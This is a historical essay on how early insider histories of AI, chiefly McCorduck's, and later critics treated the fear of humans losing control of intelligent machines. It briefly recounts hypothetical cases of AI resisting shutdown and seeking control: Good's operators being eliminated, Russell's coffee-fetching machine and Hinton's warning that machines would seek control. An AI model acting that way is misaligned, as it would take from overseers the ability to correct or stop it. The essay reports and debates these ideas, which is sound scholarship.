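The wording comes from *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from *Our Final Invention* by the documentary filmmaker James Barrat. After Good died in 2009, Barrat went to Virginia to talk to Good's friends. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and close friend for about thirty years, told him that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion, but she needed time to remember the occasion. On the last day of the visit she gave Barrat a copy of the note with some other papers. Good had submitted it, but nobody read it aloud at the ceremony, and Barrat believes that probably only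 Pendleton knew it existed.

This is fairly good evidence, because Pendleton remembered the change of mind before she found the paper, so her memory and the document support each other. Barrat was pleased with the find because he also expected an intelligence explosion to end badly, and he printed the passage with an omission and some of his own words in brackets. But the sentence about survival and extinction is too odd for anyone to have invented by accident.

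The correction is odd because, read literally, the new sentence says that people cannot become extinct unless they build the machine soon, which Good cannot have meant. He was joking by treating the original word as a misprint. He also hedged by writing "suspects", and he gave no figure for the probability of human extinction. Good was a Bayesian, a statistician who assigns probabilities to his beliefs and revises them as evidence comes in. His friend Golde Holtzman told Barrat that late in life Good raised the probability of God's existence from zero to 0.1.

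Barrat calls the note a U-turn. Good had stopped recommending the machine, but his view of the danger had changed less. He had mentioned extermination as a possible outcome in 1959, and even in his hopeful 1965 paper he required the machine to be docile. By 1998, however, he no longer expected people to take the care he had always thought necessary, because every country would be afraid that another would build it first.

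In the note, competition explains why people would build the machine in a hurry, but not why the machine would then take over. Good had given a reason in 1970, when he described how a machine might get rid of the operators who could switch it off. "Cannot prevent" is also too strong, because governments have sometimes agreed to limit weapons that each of them wanted, though such agreements are harder when a country can do the work in an office building and expects to get rich from it.

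In a 1996 interview, Good told his former pupil David Banks that he had written the 1965 paper after looking into artificial neural networks. IBM had asked him in 1960 to evaluate the Perceptron, an early machine that learned to recognise simple patterns by adjusting the strength of its connections. He thought such networks were as likely as programming to lead to an intelligent machine. Very few of the people McCorduck interviewed in the 1970s would have agreed, but he turned out to be right. A machine of the kind he had in mind would also be particularly hard to inspect.

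### McCorduck and her dissenters

At the end of the chapter "Dissenters" in her memoir, McCorduck sorts the dissenters into kinds. Some were scientists from distant fields, such as the physicist Arno Penzias, who telephoned her to explain why machines would never think. The philosophers constructed parables to prove the same thing. Vartan Gregorian, head of the New York Public Library, mistakenly thought she considered people and machines interchangeable. Weizenbaum believed that AI could succeed, but that no amount of good would make up for its potential evil.

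The list does not include anyone who expects the machines to work but doubts that people could control them. This is surprising in a book published in 2019. The chapter adds opponents who came after her history, such as the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose, but they too denied that machines could really think. She does not turn to Bostrom until near the end of the book.

McCorduck recalls that Weizenbaum telephoned her on 9 November 1979, shortly after *Machines Who Think* appeared, and spent forty minutes on its errors. His main charge was that she had presented herself as neutral when she was a partisan. As evidence he cited her acknowledgements, where she thanked Newell, Simon and Minsky for reading the final manuscript. She answered that they had read it only for technical content. Each had complained about something different, and she had had to resist writing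 the book each of them wanted.

Three of the four men she calls the founding fathers therefore saw the first history of their field before the public did. An author who knows her subjects will read every page has a reason to be kind to them, whether or not she notices it, though this does not mean that they censored the book.

She had also written in the history that Weizenbaum might have become the field's moral critic because his scientific work had dried up. In the memoir she says that she and many of his colleagues believed this. When she asked him on the telephone whether it was untrue, he did not reply. The explanation may have been true, but like Weizenbaum's complaint about the acknowledgements, it was an argument about motives, and motives are not evidence of what computers will do to society.

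She was especially offended by Weizenbaum's suggestion that AI could help to bring about another Holocaust. She told him that the most repressive societies of the time, China and the Soviet Union, ran on ballpoint pens and guns. Her examples show that a tyranny does not need computers, but computers could still help one, as she conceded forty years later. She writes that Weizenbaum had been prophetic about the techniques that corporations and governments use to track people on a huge scale, and adds that this is "a human failure, enabled by, but not the fault of, AI".

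Her portrait of the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus is harsher and funnier. When she interviewed him in 1976 and asked why the AI researchers made him so angry, he was surprised, and guessed that he might be attacking in them an excessive rationality he disliked in himself. He later refused to let her reuse her quotations from his book, so the 2004 anniversary edition omits them. This change from the 1979 text affects the case against machine intelligence, not the fear of it.

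### Intelligence, virtue and the people who own it

McCorduck had shared the founders' belief that more intelligence is like more virtue. When she was young, people had told her that a woman should not be too clever, and she hoped that intelligence outside the human head, and in particular outside the male head, would prove them wrong. She also imagined, without quite admitting it to herself, that a machine would reason without sexism or any other bigotry.

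By 2019 she called both ideas naive and the one about virtue unexamined. She explains that programs contain the assumptions of the people who write them, most of whom are white or Asian men. Programs that learn also train on thousands or even millions of past human decisions, and if those decisions were prejudiced, the programs will be too. So she had come to see for herself that a machine can be good at its task and still have bad aims, at least where prejudice is concerned.

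She is angry mostly at the companies. She once had a puzzling illness that several doctors could name but not cure, and she thought of sending her medical records to a Silicon Valley firm that claimed to search millions of scientific papers for a remedy. She decided against it because "Silicon Valley had already lost my trust". She asks how Facebook managers could in good conscience conceal what they knew about foreign interference in the 2016 American election. The profit motive, she writes, seems to be as strong as the sex drive. She considers review boards like those in research hospitals, but has little faith in them. She also doubts that customers taking their business elsewhere would help much, because they cannot choose well if they don't know what the choices are.

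She has a similar worry about governments, though in this case the machines do exactly what their owners want. Her chapter on China describes cameras and facial recognition that let the state follow its citizens, and reports that Chinese companies were selling such systems abroad. She was torn about her own country's use of AI in war. She sympathised with the Google employees who had protested against military contracts, but she had been a baby in England during the German bombing, owed her life to people who fought, and wanted the best possible defences.

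Her later worry is mostly about the people who own the machines. She writes that the issue is power, and that nobody gives up power without a fight.

A smaller part of it concerns the machines. McCorduck quotes the software engineer Ellen Ullman, who said that people lose agency when algorithms begin to create new algorithms. Mary Shaw, a software expert at Carnegie Mellon, thought self-driving cars were moving too fast towards having no human oversight. McCorduck asks who gets a warning when a system learns to do something harmful. Replacing greedy managers with honest ones would not solve this problem, because honest managers could not see inside the program either. This is almost the same fear Wiener had in 1960, and McCorduck reached it by considering traffic accidents and biased loan decisions. She does not connect it with the larger fear of superhuman machines, which she discusses in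 a separate chapter and finds much less convincing.

### Pulling the plug

In that chapter McCorduck asks, "Can't we just pull the plug?" and replies, "Who's we?" She argues that AI is an international effort and that no country would give up the advantage to its rivals. Any country that did would fall behind in every way and would have to give up computing too, since AI is where computing was always heading. She says a worldwide agreement to stop might be possible, but only after long thought. She also considers it unseemly for privileged people to bar research that could bring knowledge and ease to most of the world's people, who have neither.

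Her point about competition, that nobody can stop, is the one Good made in 1998. It led him to expect extinction, but she remained an optimist. Her argument about the poor is strong if the machines stay under control, but if they do not, the poor would lose everything along with everyone else. She also treats giving up AI and giving up its most dangerous forms as the same thing. A country could keep its telephones, medical research and air traffic computers without building a machine cleverer than all its citizens.

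She calls Bostrom's *Superintelligence* "crackling" and reports his view that human-level machines would probably arrive by the middle of the century. She agrees with him that a profound challenge is coming, but she disagrees that AI is unnatural, and she also disagrees with him about control. "Complete control is a brittle illusion," she writes, without elaborating. If she means that no one can foresee everything a complicated machine will do, she is right, and Wiener would have agreed. But partial control, good enough to correct the worst mistakes, may still be possible, and that is mostly what people who fear losing control want.

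She cites Newell's 1976 address "Fairy Tales" to show that the challenge had never been a secret. Newell, a founder of the field, described its real future in the language of legend, with trials to overcome, dangers to brave, and giants and witches to outwit. He said that people must grow in virtue and mature understanding to earn their prize. He evidently thought people would need to supply the virtue separately, which is a better sentiment than the idea that intelligence is itself a sort of virtue. However, the fairy-tale imagery gives little indication of what might go wrong.

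McCorduck became more cautious about trusting experts with the problem. In *An Epochal Scientific, Technological, And Social—"Human"—Event*, a short essay for the website Edge, McCorduck (2015) wrote that machines were likely to exceed human intelligence in speed, breadth and depth, and that there would be perils. She was glad that experts had taken charge. AI100, a Stanford study that the computer scientist Eric Horvitz and his wife Mary had funded for a hundred years, would bring together scientists, philosophers and lawyers trained to look beyond "simple visceral reactions". Four years later she still admired AI100, but she wrote that before people hand decisions to experts, they need to know who the experts are, what their goals are and whether they deserve trust.

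The experts McCorduck relied on were calm. In 2009, Horvitz called a meeting of AI researchers at Asilomar in California. They thought an explosion of machine intelligence was unlikely, but wanted better methods for understanding and verifying what complex systems might do. The first AI100 report, in 2016, described general intelligence as very far off and found no imminent threat to humankind. McCorduck thought this might comfort the anxious. The report's forecast has not held up well, since capable chatbots reached the public only six years later.

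She was much less patient with the Future of Life Institute, which held a meeting in Puerto Rico in January 2015 on the dangers of AI. She calls its alarm "Dionysian", Nietzsche's word for the irrational and ecstatic side of human nature, and AI100 "Apollonian", his word for the measured side. These labels have the same fault as her Hellenic and Hebraic attitudes. Stuart Russell, who was on the Dionysian side, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI and knew at least as much about the machines as the people on the Apollonian side did. Horvitz himself had helped organise the Puerto Rico meeting, and he told her that runaway AI was a topic of interest at AI100 as well.

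In her last chapter, McCorduck grants that the machines might subjugate or destroy the human race, but she calls both outcomes "possible, if unlikely" and remote. When people ask about her greatest worry, she says it is "what we aren't smart enough even to imagine". That fear is wise, but it is hard to reconcile with her confidence that the outcomes people have imagined are remote. In a footnote, she mentions her reply to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had invited responses to a paper on machines surpassing people. She advised, in effect, leaving the matter to whoever would one day have to live with such machines. Those people will certainly know more, but they may depend on the machines too much to act on what they know, as Minsky explained to *Life* in 1970.

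She is therefore more troubled in the memoir than in the history, and more honest about why. She had set out to explain AI to people who ignored or laughed at it, and for most of her life that was the right task. When people finally took AI seriously enough to be frightened, she seems to have taken their fear for the old scoffing. She joked to friends that these men had always been the smartest on the block and felt threatened by something that might be smarter, which was no doubt true of some of them.

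### The deep-learning generation

The people who made neural networks succeed began publishing their own accounts while the field was still taking off, so their opinions had little time to settle. These pioneers disagree sharply about the danger of machines beyond human control.

Terrence Sejnowski, a neuroscientist who worked on learning networks in the 1980s, published *The Deep Learning Revolution* in 2018. He noticed how quickly AI had gone from a supposed failure to a supposed threat to human existence after a program beat a leading Go player in 2016. He replied that people had also feared nuclear weapons and genetic engineering, and had so far survived both. He thought machine learning was a modest danger by comparison, and that people would adapt to it. These precedents are less reassuring than he suggested, because nuclear weapons have come close to being used by accident, and governments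 control them with treaties, inspectors and armed guards. Bombs and bacteria also don't try to evade the people containing them, as some people fear machines might.

Yann LeCun, who developed networks for reading handwriting and later led AI research at Facebook, published *Quand la machine apprend* in 2019. In an article that year, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people want to dominate one another because they descend from social animals that competed for rank, and that intelligence has little to do with it. They concluded that a machine, which did not evolve this way, will have no wish to take over unless somebody gives it one.

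This argument rules out the jealous robot of films, but Russell objected in a public exchange with LeCun that a machine can resist being switched off without having an instinct for survival. If its task is to fetch the coffee, it can work out that it will fail if someone turns it off first. LeCun replied that only a very foolish builder would give a powerful machine such a goal without safeguards. They disagreed largely about whether builders would get those safeguards right. LeCun expected engineers to find them by trial and error, as they did with aircraft, while Russell doubted that engineers could list them all beforehand or would get a second try. LeCun held the same opinion after chatbots arrived.

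Fei-Fei Li built ImageNet, the huge collection of labelled pictures that showed what deep learning could do. Her memoir, *The Worlds I See*, came out in November 2023. In an interview at the time, she said that she respected the concern about human extinction but considered existing risks, such as disinformation, bias and lost jobs, more urgent. She also wanted governments to pay for public research so that a few companies would not control the technology. Her position is close to McCorduck's later one, and is a judgment about priorities that depends on how soon the greater danger might come.

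Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He said he had once thought machines smarter than people were thirty to fifty years away, or even longer, but no longer believed it. Part of him regretted his life's work, and he consoled himself with the usual excuse that if he had not done it, somebody else would have.

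His reason was technical. He had spent years trying to make networks learn more as brains do, assuming that the brain's way was better, and the new language models made him suspect the opposite. Many copies of the same digital network can each study different material and then combine the changes in their connections, so that every copy has what all of them learned. People have to pass on knowledge in sentences, which is slow and loses some of it. He also argued that a machine able to set its own intermediate goals would soon learn that more control helps with almost any task. LeCun's argument does not answer this point, which does not depend on an evolved wish to dominate.

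Hinton's views changed less than the headlines of 2023 suggested. In 2015 he told a reporter from *The New Yorker* that less intelligent things do not have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones. When Bostrom asked him on the same occasion why he continued the research, he answered that the prospect of discovery was too sweet. He already doubted that people could keep control, but he kept working because he thought the problem belonged to a later generation. In a history of AI written in 2015, both remarks would have read much like Fredkin's joke about pets.

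In his speech at the Nobel banquet in December 2024, Hinton said that nobody knew whether people could stay in control of digital beings more intelligent than themselves, and that companies pursuing short-term profit would not put safety first. McCorduck had treated bad owners and uncontrollable machines as separate subjects, but Hinton made the owners part of the reason people might lose control of the machines.

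He benefited to some extent from the story of a repentant inventor, which brought him a large audience. But telling it also meant saying publicly that his best-known achievement might be a disaster, and few self-serving memoirs do that. In 2025 he proposed, as a possible remedy, that researchers try to give machines something like maternal concern for people. He drew on the one case he knew of in which the weaker party controls the stronger, a baby and its mother, which he had already used as an example in 2015. He admitted that he did not know how to give machines such concern.

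## What interview transcripts and outside historians show was left out

On 16 June 1975 McCorduck interviewed Cliff Shaw, the programmer who built the Logic Theorist with Newell and Simon. Shaw told her that he had seen AI "not as the threat continually written about in science fiction" but as "a way of going beyond the limits of operations research". Operations research uses mathematics to help large organisations, first armed forces and later companies, decide how to use their people, money and equipment. McCorduck did not follow up on the remark. Philip Mirowski, an economics professor at Notre Dame who writes about the history of science, found it in her transcripts and quoted it in his 2003 review of *Machines Who Think* for *AI Magazine*.

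Shaw's remark partly supports the common view, because Shaw, one of the field's first programmers, placed the threat in science fiction. But it fits poorly with the opening of McCorduck's book, because he described his work as a practical improvement on an existing technique rather than an ancient dream come true.

### An ancient dream or a tool for managers

Mirowski attributed the book's "sleek narrative", which most later histories followed, to how McCorduck chose her material. She had written that AI did not come from a search for solutions to practical problems, and that she liked to think of it as the "scientific apotheosis" of a cultural tradition. A writer who believes this will present the golem as a forerunner of AI and give little attention to a Navy contract. Textbooks adopted her story. Mirowski's example is a textbook that Nilsson published in 1998, twelve years before his own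 history.

Mirowski also thought the book relied heavily on Simon. He saw Simon's opinions in its disdain for philosophers, its choice of the Dartmouth meeting as the turning point, and its emphasis on symbol processing, which treats thinking as the manipulation of symbols by rules. He complained that McCorduck had not revealed how much her friendships at Carnegie Mellon had influenced the account. This is a little harsh, since she thanked Newell and Simon in her acknowledgements for reading the manuscript, but she did not mention the sherry or the salon there.

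McCorduck did not follow Simon on operations research, though. Simon said repeatedly that the history of AI went back almost to the beginnings of operations research. By his account, people applied the tools of both fields to management problems in the decade after 1955, and the fields went separate ways after about 1960. Mirowski found only two mentions of operations research in McCorduck's text. One is in a comment on Charles Babbage, the Victorian designer of calculating engines. In the other, McCorduck notes that Simon and Newell first delivered their famous forecasts to the Operations Research Society of America. The subtitle of the published version called their work "the next advance in operations research".

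In Mirowski's alternative history, operations research had some successes by the mid-1950s but risked becoming a routine service, like accountancy. It worked on problems that somebody had already stated precisely. Newell and Simon wanted to tackle the vaguer strategic problems of a chief executive or a four-star general, which call for intuition and judgement. A program that imitated human judgement might handle them. The Logic Theorist came out of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation with close ties to the American military. In the early 1950s RAND had more programmers in one place than anywhere else in the world. From 1962 to 1975 AI depended overwhelmingly on military money. Mirowski argues that the officials who supplied it presented the research as useful for decisions, command and logistics, not as an attempt to build artificial people. One of them was Marvin Denicoff of the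 Office of Naval Research, which McCorduck later asked to fund her history.

The evidence that the military paid for AI research is very good, but it is less clear that AI as a whole grew out of operations research. In *Conjoined Twins*, a 2023 column in Communications of the ACM, the historian of computing Thomas Haigh confirms that Newell and Simon worked in a business school, but McCarthy and Minsky founded their laboratory at MIT, and in the 1960s the field developed mainly within computer science. Mirowski's account therefore fits Pittsburgh better than MIT or Stanford. Two of his best sources are Simon and Simon's collaborator Shaw, even though he thinks McCorduck listened too much to Simon.

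Haigh's column does support Mirowski on a smaller point, that the border between AI and operations research was partly a matter of labels. In 1968 Nilsson and two colleagues published A*, a route-finding method they had developed for the robot Shakey, and it became a standard AI technique. Edsger Dijkstra's earlier, closely related method had no connection with AI. Nobody called the main techniques of operations research AI either, although they too search for the best of many possible plans.

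Mirowski also reads too much into Shaw's remark when he says that Shaw explicitly rejected McCorduck's story. Her story was that people had always dreamed of thinking machines, while Shaw was rejecting the idea of a threat. He might have agreed with her about the dream and still have thought that his own reasons were more practical.

### Who commands the machines?

Mirowski was interested in where AI came from and did not discuss the fear of losing control, but his argument bears on it. When a history begins with golems and brazen heads, readers meet the fear as part of a legend and naturally go on thinking of it that way. Beginning with generals and managers who want help with their decisions leads readers to ask who will command the machines, and what happens when a machine's answer is not the one its commander needed.

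The techniques of operations research show how this could happen without any monster. In linear programming, one of the most important, the user writes down a quantity to maximise, such as profit, and limits, such as the available hours of labour. The method finds the plan that yields the most of that quantity within the limits. Anything the user forgot to write down does not affect the result. Wiener's bottle factory goes bankrupt in this way. Shaw hoped that AI would go beyond such "well-specified problems" to ones where nobody can write down the whole aim. The machine then has to fill in part of the aim for itself, and the owner may not find out how until it is too late.

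Mirowski mentions that early AI had close ties to war gaming. Wiener's warning about a machine that learns nuclear strategy from a war game can sound like a modern legend when it follows a chapter on the golem, but after a chapter on RAND it would sound like a comment on work his contemporaries might soon be doing.

A different opening chapter might not change much, however. Who commands the machines is a separate question from whether anybody can, because a general can have full command of a machine that does terrible things. A writer who starts with power may ask only the first question, as McCorduck herself did with Feigenbaum in *The Fifth Generation*.

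There is also a good defense of McCorduck against Mirowski. *Machines Who Think* is subtitled "A Personal Inquiry", and Mirowski acknowledges that she admitted the book was personal and impressionistic. Her subjects did speak of old dreams. Newell called his 1976 address "Fairy Tales", and decades later Nilsson opened his history with a chapter on "Dreams and Dreamers". Her explanation is also compatible with Mirowski's, since an old dream may explain why a young mathematician wanted to build a thinking machine, and military money explains how he got a computer to try it on.

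This is a better defense of her choice of theme than of her neglect of the funders. Mirowski quotes a passage from her chapter on applied AI in which she expects programs that replace well-paid professionals to "meet mighty resistance". She adds that nobody had recorded any yet, because nobody had had the resources to move the programs out of the laboratory on a large scale. So she knew that funding would determine when the machines began to affect people's lives, but she left out how much the funders had already decided.

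Crevier, whose book Mirowski considered the only other serious popular history, was sometimes more forthcoming about such matters. By Mirowski's account, Newell and Simon deliberately left it unclear whether they wanted machines that would replace people or help them, because this was the best way to get a new science started. As evidence that they blurred the line between science and engineering, Mirowski cites an admission by Newell that Crevier printed. An insider history can therefore preserve an awkward fact if its author asks about it. The ambiguity about replacing or helping people matters here because people mainly fear being surpassed by machines that would replace them, and the founders had a reason not to say which kind they were building.

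### How the winners' version of events becomes official

Mirowski's case rests partly on what one writer left unused, but writers leave out most of what people tell them. A better-documented example of participants' accounts becoming the accepted history concerns the perceptron, the learning machine that IBM asked Good to evaluate in 1960.

Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron in the late 1950s with military funding. *Between the Booms*, a later column by Haigh in Communications of the ACM, describes a crude camera with 400 picture elements that fed signals through a layer of 512 adjustable weights to eight outputs. Rosenblatt was at first as prominent as Newell, Simon, Minsky and McCarthy. In 1969 Minsky and Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book of mathematical proofs about what such machines could not do.

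A standard example shows this kind of limit. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, with weights *a* and *b*, and outputs "yes" only when the weighted total exceeds a threshold *t*. We want it to output "yes" only when exactly one input is 1.

1. With both inputs at 0 the total is 0, and the answer must be "no", so *t* is at least 0.
2. With only the first input at 1 the answer must be "yes", so *a* is greater than *t*. By the same reasoning, *b* is greater than *t*.
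3. Then *a* + *b* is greater than 2*t*, and since *t* is not negative, it is also greater than *t*.
4. But with both inputs at 1 the answer must be "no", which requires *a* + *b* to be no greater than *t*. This is a contradiction, so no choice of weights will work.

The proof is correct, but it applies only to a single layer of weights. A network with another layer in between can do the task easily, though nobody in the 1960s had a good way to train one. No solution became popular until 1986, when Hinton and two colleagues published their article on backpropagation, a method for working out how much each weight has contributed to an error.

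In the official history, Minsky and Papert's proofs about one neural network design showed that further progress with neural networks was impossible and that researchers had to abandon them. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argues that this reading resulted from the rise of symbolic AI as an institution, with its own authorities and its own way of distributing money. Researchers working on the problem had interpreted the proofs in several ways. When neural networks revived in the late 1980s, the official history changed, although the theorems had stayed the same.

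Haigh gives a small example of how well the official version worked. As a student in 1994, he helped write a profile of the AI group at Manchester University, whose professor described neural networks as the "most recent" of the field's few successes. Haigh was startled when he reread this years later, because by then he knew that neural networks dated back to the beginning of AI. They had disappeared from AI textbooks by the 1980s, so even a professor could mistake their revival for a new invention.

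The new official history also contained exaggerations. Papert complained in *One AI or Many?* that the standard account had cast him in a "romantic story" that echoed a fairy tale, in which cybernetics had two daughters, one natural and one artificial. Triple Ampersand (2020), an essay that draws on Olazaran's work, reports a belief that *Perceptrons* led to fifteen years without AI research. That belief is greatly exaggerated, because in those years researchers built the expert systems that made AI a business.

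The perceptron is relevant to the fear of losing control because the histories left out learning machines, the kind Wiener and Good had in mind. By Mirowski's account, *Machines Who Think* similarly treats cybernetics as the failure that pointed the way forward for AI. Readers who learn that cybernetics failed have little reason to look up what Wiener, its founder, said about control. His warning could therefore disappear along with his science without anyone suppressing it on purpose.

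The supporters of neural networks were a recognisable group that had lost an argument, and they had every reason to correct the record after neural networks revived, but researchers who worried about control formed no such group. Minsky, whose worries had appeared in *Life*, was on the winning side of the perceptron dispute.

### What recent historians say about the insider books

Academic historians have only recently begun studying AI in larger numbers, and they are critical of its founding stories. Ali, Dick and colleagues, in *Histories of artificial intelligence*, the introduction to a 2023 collection of essays, call it an origin myth that AI was invented at Dartmouth in 1956 or by Turing in 1950. They describe the early histories by people in the field, including Newell's and Nilsson's, as the informed perspectives of "reflective practitioners", and remark that many early accounts concentrated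 on a small Western elite. Powell is harsher in the same collection, naming McCorduck and Crevier as insiders who tend to celebrate heroes. Garvey also counts both among the insiders who wrote most of the field's history.

In *Animo nullius*, another essay in the collection, Penn (2023) argues that internalist accounts overemphasise dramatic breaks such as the Dartmouth meeting and the AI winters, and so hide what stayed the same, including support from companies and the state. His account of the Dartmouth grant helps correct the legend. The Rockefeller Foundation gave $7,500 of the $13,500 that the organisers wanted. One of its directors privately doubted that it should do anything at all. The official who approved the money called it a "modest gamble" and had urged the organisers to invite psychologists, to keep the others from speculating too wildly about the brain.

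These historians write a great deal about control, but usually about the control of people. Ali and colleagues place AI in a history of management that began in the 1500s, and see it as a way for states and companies to consolidate power. Penn compares the way technology companies take possession of data with the way colonial powers took land. Both ask who commands the machines, the question that Mirowski's version of the story raises. Jill Lepore takes up the same question in *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026), where, according to Scientific American, she asks how the robots in the familiar apocalypse story got so much power and who gave it to them.

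The question is a good one, and McCorduck came to it late. But a historian can answer it without addressing the fear of losing control, because someone who assumes that the machines will serve their owners has no reason to ask whether the owners can stop them. Outside historians can therefore overlook that fear as easily as insiders did. They often worry less about the machines than about the builders, whom the insiders trusted.

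Powell is the clear exception, since the meeting at Lake Como in 1972 is her subject and the researchers there listed loss of control among their risks. She found that only one earlier historical account had mentioned the meeting at all, a 2016 book by Margaret Boden, a philosopher who had long written about AI. By that count neither McCorduck, Crevier nor Nilsson mentions it. Boden also got an important fact wrong. She wrote that McCarthy had refused to take part because it was too soon to speculate, but the Rockefeller Foundation's records list him as an expert speaker. Boden's version makes the founder look indifferent to a question that he had travelled to Italy to discuss. (Outside historians make slips too. Powell places McCarthy at MIT in 1972, ten years after he had left for Stanford.)

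This is the best evidence that researchers really did discuss the fear and that the insider histories left the discussion out. McCorduck decided to write her book thirteen months after the meeting, and she interviewed one of the men who had been there. Michie's correspondence shows that he invited Nilsson, who could not attend. So Nilsson, who wrote the most technical of these histories, had known since the early 1970s that a leading colleague thought the dangers of machine intelligence deserved an international conference.

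The archives also show how concern for money affected what researchers were willing to say about danger, which an internalist history would miss. In April 1971 Michie described the meeting to the foundation only in terms of threats, including unemployment and military dangers. He originally wanted to call the meeting "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker". By the time it took place, the title referred to "social implications", and the written outline gave about as much space to benefits as to risks. Michie had meanwhile learned that Lighthill's report would probably cost him his funding. Powell suggests that this may explain the change, and the timing fits, though she has no letter in which Michie says so. In McCarthy's case she blames optimism. He planned to tell the meeting that AI would help people understand the consequences of their policies much better, which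 is close to Good's hope that the machine would tell us how to control it.

Powell does not share the researchers' interest in superhuman machines. She thinks their attention to a distant future resembles that of present-day researchers who worry about machines as capable as people and neglect more immediate harms. The outline from Lake Como suggests that people can worry about both, since it lists loss of control alongside computer aids for "political megalomaniacs" and city control networks that disregard human values.

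Powell's research also gives McCorduck a partial excuse. After the meeting Michie asked for £4,000 for a two-year study of the subject with the same group, although Lord Balfour, a banker and the only participant from outside the field, warned him that the others had shown "rather little support" for the idea. Michie tried to arrange another conference on the Greek island of Spetsai in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but failed each time for lack of money and participants. By then Balfour was his main correspondent on the subject. During these years McCorduck was travelling between MIT, Stanford and Pittsburgh with her tape recorder. Most of the leading researchers did not come when a colleague invited them to discuss losing control, so a chronicler who wrote down what they wanted to talk about would have heard very little about it.
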